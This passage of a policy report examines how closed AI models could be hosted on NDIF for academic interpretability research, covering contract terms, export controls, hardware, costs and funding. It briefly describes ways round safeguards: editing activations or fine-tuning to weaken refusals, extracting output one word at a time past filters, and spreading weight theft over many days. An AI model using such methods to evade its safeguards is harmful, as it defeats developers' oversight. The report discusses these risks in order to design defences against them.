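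The parties would also have to decide how long to keep the records. Anthropic requires customer data for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

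Keeping prompts and code for 30 days may be enough, but the host should keep export totals for as long as the model is on the service. A group of accounts might spread a theft over 50 days, as in the earlier example, and the host would never see the whole theft in 30 days of totals.

### Publication and security fixes

The NIST template lets the agency publish the test results, its own analysis and anonymised conversations without the developer's approval. The developer may publish its own chatbot's replies but not the rest of the conversations it recorded.

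Researchers who study a model's internals could accidentally reveal details that the developer keeps secret. If a paper locates a fact in "layer 40 of 80", competitors learn how many layers the model has. The paper could place the fact "halfway through the model" instead, and most readers would lose little. The developer therefore has a legitimate reason to review drafts, but it might use the review to delay or weaken criticism.

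Anthropic's agreement with METR, which allows narrow redactions but no veto, suggests a compromise. An NDIF contract could list the secrets a developer may remove from a paper, such as the model's number of layers, its width and any hidden instructions. Researchers could tell readers that the developer had removed something, and an independent reviewer could settle disputes.

Security flaws need a separate deadline. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and NDIF could adopt the same limit. Suppose a team sends its draft to the developer on 1 March, and the developer has 30 days to request redactions. The draft describes an attack that also works on a model the developer still sells. The team can publish its other findings after 31 March but must hold back the details of the attack until 30 May or until the developer fixes the flaw,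 whichever comes first.

A set publication date matters because some flaws have no complete fix, and researchers who had to wait for one might never be able to publish. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model that resists every attempt to bypass its safeguards.

### Break-ins, mistakes and damage

The NIST template sets no deadline for reporting a security incident. It may not need one, because NIST never holds the model. NDIF's host would hold the model, so it should have to tell the developer within a day if someone escapes from the sandbox, steals a key or exports data that the limits should have blocked. It should also tell any researchers whose work the intruder could have read.

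The developer should have to report problems too. For example, if it learns that the copy on NDIF differs from the model it described, researchers need to know before they publish.

Some findings may be urgent enough to report to a public authority. The NIST template preserves employees' existing legal rights to tell Congress or an inspector general about wrongdoing or a serious danger. University researchers may not have the same rights as federal employees, so their contract should state that confidentiality doesn't prevent them from telling the government about a serious danger.

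Liability may be the hardest term to settle. A university is unlikely to promise full compensation for the theft of a model. If a retired model had cost $50 million to train, that compensation would be more than five times NDIF's original $9 million award from NSF. NIST's template doesn't solve the problem, because it refers to federal laws on claims against the government, which don't cover a university.

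The host could accept liability up to its insurance limit, and the developer could bear any further loss unless the host had deliberately or recklessly broken the rules. The developer would then be relying mainly on the technical protections, since compensation could not make leaked weights secret again.

### Ending the agreement

Under the NIST template, NIST deletes the developer's software and credentials within 60 days of a project's ordinary end, except for one secure copy that it may keep as a record. But it can continue to use the replies the chatbot produced, even if the developer has withdrawn.

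Activations don't fit easily into either group. They are experimental results that a researcher may need to answer a critic, but they also contain information about the weights. The parties could agree that researchers keep everything they have already exported within the limits. The host would keep larger files in sealed storage for a few years, and an approved reviewer could examine them if someone challenged a published result.

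In an emergency, either the developer or the host should be able to switch off the model immediately. The contract could require a developer that does so to give written reasons within two days, to prevent it from using this power to stop an embarrassing study. The panel could then order the host to restart the model after two weeks unless the danger remained or a legal order still applied.

### Misuse through the internals

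Someone who can change a model's activations or train it further can weaken its training to refuse dangerous requests. The developer therefore couldn't rely on those refusals to prevent harm when drawing up a contract with NDIF, although it partly relies on them with ordinary customers.

NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. But CAISI's evaluators work for the government and can test models in classified settings, so this doesn't show that a developer would offer the same versions to a large group of academics.

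A developer would have to decide whether researchers who can change a model's activations should face stricter access rules than people who only chat with it. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both from June 2026, are an example. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a much smaller group. Researchers who could change Fable 5's activations might be able to make it behave more like Mythos 5, so Anthropic would have reason to admit them under the stricter rules it uses for Mythos 5.

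The problem is greater for GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). OpenAI restricts the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. If OpenAI made such a model available through NDIF, it would have three main ways to limit misuse.

It could admit only vetted users, perhaps those already approved to test the restricted abilities. This would leave out most of the academics NDIF was built for, and someone could still steal an approved user's key.

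The service could also check the text the model produces and block dangerous answers before they reach the researcher's code. The check would have to track text across several requests, because a user could ask for one word at a time and add each word to the next prompt. It would also hinder some useful research, because researchers who study refusals need to send dangerous requests. But in many of those studies, the service could stop the model after a few words and report only whether it had begun to comply.

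Hosting an older or less capable model is the safest choice, because it limits the harm even if the other measures fail. The developer could compare the model's dangerous abilities with those of the best open models. If anyone can already download an open model that is at least as capable in these areas and remove its refusals, the closed model would give criminals little new help. Researchers would still learn how that developer's training works, but they would have to wait to study the models that pose the greatest risks.

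### Foreign researchers and export rules

A US order in June 2026 showed how suddenly a closed model can become unavailable. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer. AP's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) describes the order as the government's most significant step until then to restrict access to the most advanced models.

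Chow (2026) writes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow method, used to find minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The dispute matters for NDIF because its users could probably weaken the safeguards much more reliably than people who can only write prompts.

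On 26 June, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, from the restriction on Mythos 5. The partners that Anthropic announced were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so most academics would presumably still have had to wait. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June after a security review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

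It is unclear whether the order was lawful. According to the analysis in Mondaq, the department had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The order also treated remote use of the model as an export, although the department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't clearly have this power already. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

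Under the older opinions, NDIF's users might have a weaker defence than ordinary customers because they would receive activations and gradients as well as text. The government could argue that the activations and gradients reveal controlled information about the model. Developers and universities should get legal advice on this before a pilot starts.

In November 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced computer chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule removes a Biden-era control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration had already said it wouldn't enforce. This may make it easier for NDIF's host to have foreign staff work on a closed model, although the department could still issue an order about a particular model.

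The same rule restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously said that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. The new limit is 12 million units of a standard measure of processing power, which equals about 760 H200s (one of the chips NDIF uses) at roughly 15,800 units each. NDIF is unlikely to lend that much capacity to such companies.

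An order like the one in June would affect NDIF much more. NDIF requires a US affiliation or collaborator, but a foreign student at a US university could meet this condition and still have lost access under the June order. A university login doesn't normally prove a user's nationality. Anthropic found it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, and NDIF would probably also have to switch off the model for everyone.

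Many research teams include people from several countries. The 2024 paper on NDIF lists German universities among the affiliations of two of its authors. If only some members of a team could use a model, the others might have to stop using any shared program that sent requests to it. Mondaq warns companies about the same problem with internal tools that contact a restricted model automatically.

The contract could admit foreign researchers on the same terms as everyone else unless the law forbids it. It should also state who will tell users about an order, who will check nationality if necessary, and whether a suspended team will get its lost time back.

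### A first pilot with a retired model

A retired model, one the developer no longer sells, would be a good choice for a first pilot because its theft would probably harm the developer less than the theft of a current product, and nobody would need to update it for customers. NDIF has run a limited pilot before, for Llama 3.1 405B, whose early testers Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank.

The outline below assumes that the developer deposits the weights with NDIF's host. The periods and numbers are starting points for negotiation.

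| Term | Rule for the pilot | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One retired text model with fixed weights, no more dangerous than the best open models | NIST requires an unchanging starting state; the rest is a suggestion |
| Length | Twelve months of experiments, then six months for repeats and reviewers' requests | None; a suggestion |
| Users | An independent panel selects 20 university teams; the developer may object for listed reasons | None; a suggestion |
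| Experiments | Teams may read and change activations, use gradients and train probes at approved access points, but may not calculate the weights | Bau proposes a ban on weight extraction; the rest is a suggestion |
| Exports | All teams together may export up to a tenth of the size of a four-bit copy | None; a suggestion |
| Records | The host keeps prompts and code for 30 days and export totals for the whole pilot; the developer normally sees only totals | Anthropic keeps customer data for 30 days; the rest is a suggestion |
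| Publication | The developer has 30 days to remove listed secrets; teams hold back details of attacks on current models for up to 90 days | Anthropic's agreement with METR allows narrow redactions; the deadlines are suggestions |
| Incidents | The host and the developer report serious incidents to each other within 24 hours | None; a suggestion |
| Liability | The host pays up to its insured amount; the developer doesn't sue researchers who followed the procedure | None; a suggestion |
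| Suspension | The developer or host may stop the service at once but must give reasons within two days | The order of June 2026 shows the need; the rule is a suggestion |
| Foreign researchers | Foreign researchers have the same access as others unless the law forbids it | None; a suggestion |
| Deletion | The host deletes the weights within 60 days of the end; the developer keeps a sealed copy for five years | NIST deletes the developer's software within 60 days; the sealed copy is a suggestion |

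If the model had 200 billion weights, a four-bit copy would be 100 gigabytes, and all the teams together could export 10 gigabytes. Each of the 20 teams would get 500 megabytes for the whole pilot. That is enough for 50,000 patching studies like the one described earlier, which returned 10 kilobytes, but not for exporting the activations used to train a sparse autoencoder.

If the developer ran the service on its own machines instead, the host's liability for stolen weights would largely disappear. But researchers would need much stronger promises about who could read their experiments, and a way to check that the developer was running the right model.

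The developer's strongest objection is that a retired model may still contain current secrets. Its successor may have a similar design or have been trained on similar data, and an attack on one may work on the other. The developer could reduce this risk by choosing a model whose design it has since abandoned. If all its retired models closely resemble its current ones, it would have good reason not to deposit any.

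NCSA and Northeastern could object to guarding a company's valuable secret when NSF funded NDIF to study open models. A theft could damage their reputation and interrupt the service for other users, even if the contract limited what they had to pay. Separate machines would protect the existing service from some of these problems, but the universities would still have to explain a theft to NSF and the public. They might reasonably ask the developer to run the first pilot itself.

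The main problem for researchers is that the developer could choose an old, harmless model and then claim that it had opened itself to independent study. Researchers might learn little about the models people actually use. The panel could require the developer to say publicly how the retired model differs from its current ones, and the contract could forbid the developer from presenting the pilot as evidence that its current models are safe. NIST's template has a similar rule that bars developers from claiming that taking part means the government endorses their product.

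## What would it cost, and who could pay?

A pilot with one retired model might cost $1.1 million to $2.2 million a year, and a service for a model with a trillion weights might cost $2.6 million to $6.2 million a year. Both are rough estimates based on the prices and salaries assumed below. NDIF's NSF grant comes to about $2.25 million a year, but NDIF needs that money for the service it already runs.

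### What the present grant covers

NDIF's grant runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record. NSF had committed $6,191,643 by August 2025, up from $1,609,400 at the start. NSF had announced a total of $9 million, so about $2.8 million had not yet been committed. Agencies often commit large grants in stages, so the difference doesn't mean NDIF has lost money.

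The award summary describes NDIF's purpose as experiments on "the largest-scale open AI systems". It doesn't explicitly exclude closed models, and the full agreement may be more specific, but hosting one would probably be a change of scope that needs NSF's approval. Work on nnsight would be easier to justify, because the summary describes the library as a tool for research on AI models in general. For instance, NDIF could probably use the grant to isolate researchers' code better, since this would also protect users of open models.

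NDIF's $9 million grant apparently doesn't pay for the computers. The record shows no plans to pass money to another institution, and NSF funds NCSA separately. NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* describes one such payment, for the two systems that NDIF has used. The existing service therefore costs the government more than the $9 million.

Private donors have supported some of the people involved. In their paper, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, for supporting six of them, including Bau, and Manifund, a platform for smaller grants, for supporting one. On the June 2026 mirror of its home page, NDIF also acknowledges support from the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF-led programme that gives researchers access to computing, data and AI models. The page doesn't specify what NAIRR gives NDIF.

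### What fits on NDIF's machines

The same mirror lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. NDIF confirms both GPU types on its own site, but not the numbers. The numbers are plausible because NCSA's *Delta Hardware and Network* lists eight machines of the H200 type and 100 of the A40 type.

Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight hold 1,128 gigabytes. The table shows how much of this would be left after loading different models.

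| Model | Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Memory left on eight H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion weights, as in the pilot example | 16 | 400 GB | 728 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16 | 810 GB | 318 GB |
| One trillion weights | 4 | 500 GB | 628 GB |
| One trillion weights | 8 | 1,000 GB | 128 GB |
| One trillion weights | 16 | 2,000 GB | None (872 GB too little) |

A trillion-weight model fits at 8 bits, leaving 128 gigabytes for experiments. Gradients need the most memory, because the machine must keep many intermediate results until the backward pass uses them. In Llama 3.1 405B, the outputs of all the layers take 4.1 gigabytes for a 1,000-token text. Assuming the backward pass needs 15 arrays of that size, one such text takes about 62 gigabytes. Two researchers requesting gradients in the same batch would then use 124 of the 128 gigabytes, and a larger model would probably need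 more.

It would still be possible to train a small add-on using short texts, but not to fine-tune every weight. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per weight, or 16 terabytes for this model. That would take 15 machines with eight H200s each, almost twice as many as Delta has.

The 24 A40s hold another 1,152 gigabytes, but that memory is split across six machines with 192 gigabytes each, and the network between machines is much slower than the connections inside one. The A40s would be more useful for running researchers' code or hosting small models.

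Even the 200-billion-weight model would leave only 728 gigabytes free on the existing H200 machine, too little for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits. NDIF would have to unload the closed model whenever someone wanted to use the largest Llama. A pilot should therefore have its own machine, which would also keep the secret weights away from the open service. A second machine would bring the total to 2,256 gigabytes, just enough for a trillion weights at 16 bits.

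NDIF may also lose its machines before its grant ends. ACCESS is the NSF-funded programme that gives researchers time on shared supercomputers, and in December 2025 its *CiDeR Resource Detail* listed Delta's GPUs as available until 31 August 2027. NCSA may extend that date. If it doesn't, an 18-month pilot starting in January 2027 would lose its computers after eight months. Even with an extension, NDIF's grant would end two months before the pilot did.

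DeltaAI, NCSA's newer system, is a possible replacement. Each machine has four 96-gigabyte GPUs, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Hardware and Network*. A trillion-weight model at 16 bits would take up six of its 152 machines.

### An estimate of the yearly cost

The estimate compares a pilot for 20 university teams, using a retired model with 200 billion weights, with a service for 100 teams using a trillion-weight model at 16 bits. In both cases the host holds the weights and researchers share one copy of the model. All the figures below are assumptions:

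- Renting an H200 costs $3 to $6 an hour, day and night. Each extra dollar adds about $70,000 a year for a machine with eight.
- The pilot uses eight H200s for the model and four for researchers' code. The larger service uses 16 and eight.
- Storage costs $20 to $100 per terabyte per month. The pilot needs 20 terabytes and the larger service 100, enough for one layer's activations for three billion tokens.
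- An engineer costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and overheads. The pilot needs two or three more than NDIF has now, and the larger service four to eight.
- Each team submits two large results a month for human review, and each review takes two to four hours. A reviewer costs $150,000 for 1,800 hours of work.
- The amounts for audits, lawyers and insurance are guesses, and insurance is the least certain.

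| Yearly cost, in thousands of dollars | Pilot | Larger service |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs for the model | 210–420 | 420–840 |
| GPUs for researchers' code | 105–210 | 210–420 |
| Storage | 5–24 | 24–120 |
| Security and software engineers | 500–750 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Review of large results | 80–160 | 400–800 |
| Security audits and attempted break-ins | 100–300 | 300–1,000 |
| Lawyers and insurance | 100–300 | 200–1,000 |
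| **Total** | **1,100–2,164** | **2,554–6,180** |

Engineers are the largest item in both columns, and GPUs make up only 20 to 29% of the total. NDIF lists three software engineers on its team, and even the pilot would nearly double that number. The new engineers would have to separate researchers' code from the weights, check every user's permissions, count exports and respond to alarms.

Two or three engineers couldn't watch the service all the time. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, which requires at least five employees once holidays and illness are included. A pilot could instead shut down automatically when an alarm went off, or run only during working hours.

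The estimate also assumes that people review only large results. Checking every experiment would take 40 hours for each day a researcher works, or 800 hours a day with one researcher on each of the 20 teams. That would require 100 full-time reviewers and cost $15 million a year, about seven times the high estimate for the whole pilot.

Sharing one copy of the model saves a similar amount, but it is safe only if researchers' code can't interfere with other people's work. Ten permanent copies of the trillion-weight model would need 160 GPUs, which would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million a year. The nine extra copies would cost as much as employing 15 to 30 engineers, so paying engineers to make sharing safe would be much cheaper.

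Teams could also book private copies for limited periods. Ten teams that each used one for 1,000 hours a year would need 160,000 GPU hours, not much more than the 140,160 needed to keep a single shared copy running all year. But teams could not run quick experiments outside their booked hours.

The estimate leaves out researchers' salaries, the developer's own staff, any loss from a theft, and a special secure facility like the one in the draft SL5 standard. A developer that ran the service itself would already have GPUs and a security team, so it would mainly pay for the interface and for the people who dealt with researchers.

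### Government money

The main advantage of NSF funding is that researchers can criticise a developer without risking their budget. NSF also pays for NDIF already, so it could add to an existing project. But NSF's own budget was very uncertain in 2026.

Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for the 2026 financial year. For 2027, the president requested less than half of that, $3.96 billion, and the House bill included $7 billion, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The Senate's draft included a modest increase, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026), published four weeks before the 11 December funding deadline.

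Research funding that Congress has approved may still not reach the work it was meant for. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that NSF had withheld about a fifth of its main research budget over the past year. According to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*, the administration wanted to spend the money on other priorities, including AI and quantum computing. NSF said it had moved the money to priorities that fit the administration's plans.

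NDIF might benefit from the $5 billion that the U.S. government promised in July 2026 for AI in federally supported science, even though the government expected total research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). NDIF would have to compete for this money with projects that use AI to make discoveries in other fields, which is a different goal from explaining how AI works.

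Government funding can also create political pressure. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* describes messages from Zachary Terrell, who worked at NSF for DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. In May 2025, he wrote that the White House had sent him a list of misinformation-related grants for NSF to end. The president's science adviser later told Congress that the White House was not involved in choosing which proposals NSF funds. A study of how a model represents political claims could attract similar attention, so NDIF should have an independent panel choose the projects even if the government pays.

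NSF funds AI infrastructure on a much larger scale than a closed-model pilot would need. Its $75 million award *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science* supports open models that work with images and data as well as text. According to the award's summary, the best models are proprietary, and the project responds by supporting open alternatives. NSF could reasonably ask why it should also pay to protect a company's secrets.

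NAIRR may be a better fit, because companies already take part and its goals include interpretability, security and trust. The programme began as a pilot in 2024. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years in September 2026 to run an operations centre for the programme. This money is for coordination, training and a shared website, so NDIF would still need separate funding for GPUs and security staff.

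### Money or computers from developers

A developer that wanted outsiders to study its model could pay for the service. Companies already contribute to public research through NAIRR, whose partners include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026). NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners. A company has less influence over individual projects when it contributes through a public programme than when it pays researchers directly.

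NDIF would have little independence if one developer paid its bills month by month, because the developer could stop paying after an embarrassing paper without using any of the formal powers in its contract. The developer could avoid this problem by paying for the whole 18-month pilot in advance, which would cost about $1.7 million to $3.2 million at the estimated yearly rates. The host would hold the money, and the developer couldn't reclaim it in response to what researchers published.

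GPUs account for less than a third of the estimated cost, so donated computers would leave most of it uncovered, including pay for engineers and reviewers. If the machines stayed in the developer's data centre, researchers would also lose some of the independence that a deposit with NDIF would give them.

### Foundations and user fees

A foundation could pay for the parts of the service that should be independent of the developer. In the pilot, reviewers, lawyers and insurance cost an estimated $180,000 to $460,000 a year. The developer could pay for the machines, engineers and security audits, and the foundation could pay for the rest and for the panel that chooses the users. This would work only if the foundation had no large investment in the developer or its competitors.

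Foundations and NSF have planned to share much larger costs before. In an NSF call reproduced by Granted AI, NSF and the Simons Foundation, which supports science and mathematics, each planned to provide up to $20 million for as many as two AI research institutes. Grants were to average $4 million a year, which would be within the range for the larger closed-model service. Such grants usually last a few years, so NDIF would eventually need a renewal or another funder.

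User fees would make the service less dependent on any one funder, but academics would find them hard to afford. If the 20 teams split the pilot's cost equally, each would pay $55,000 to $108,000 a year. Well-funded laboratories might pay this, but smaller universities, which NDIF was partly meant to help, would probably drop out.

Companies could pay more than academics. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker already has paying customers who train models remotely, and companies that build products on a closed model might pay to inspect it. Four customers paying $275,000 each would cover the low estimate for the pilot. But a service that depended on these customers might prioritize their work over academic research. NDIF would also have to check whether NSF-funded equipment could be used commercially.

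NDIF could ration access by giving each team a fixed number of credits. ACCESS gives projects credits, and an hour on an H200 uses three times as many as an hour on the older A100. A similar system at NDIF would discourage waste but wouldn't bring in any income.

### A levy or a legal duty

A law could make developers pay even if they didn't want outside research. Illinois's SB 315 already makes them pay for compliance audits. The larger service would cost between 0.5% and 1.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for bigger companies. The state could collect the money as a levy and pass it to an independent host, so that developers wouldn't pay the people who studied their models.

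The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a comparable system. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their products, under a law that Congress renews every five years. The fees give the agency a steadier income than a single research grant would. But the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry before each renewal, and critics worry that this makes it too responsive to the companies it regulates.

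A levy on AI developers could create the same problem, and it would take years to pass and implement. It would also be harder to justify than the FDA's fees, which pay for reviews that companies need before they can sell a drug. Research on a model's internals may produce useful knowledge without answering a question a regulator has to decide. Lawmakers would therefore have a stronger case for making developers pay for specific safety checks than for open-ended academic research, even if both used the same machines.
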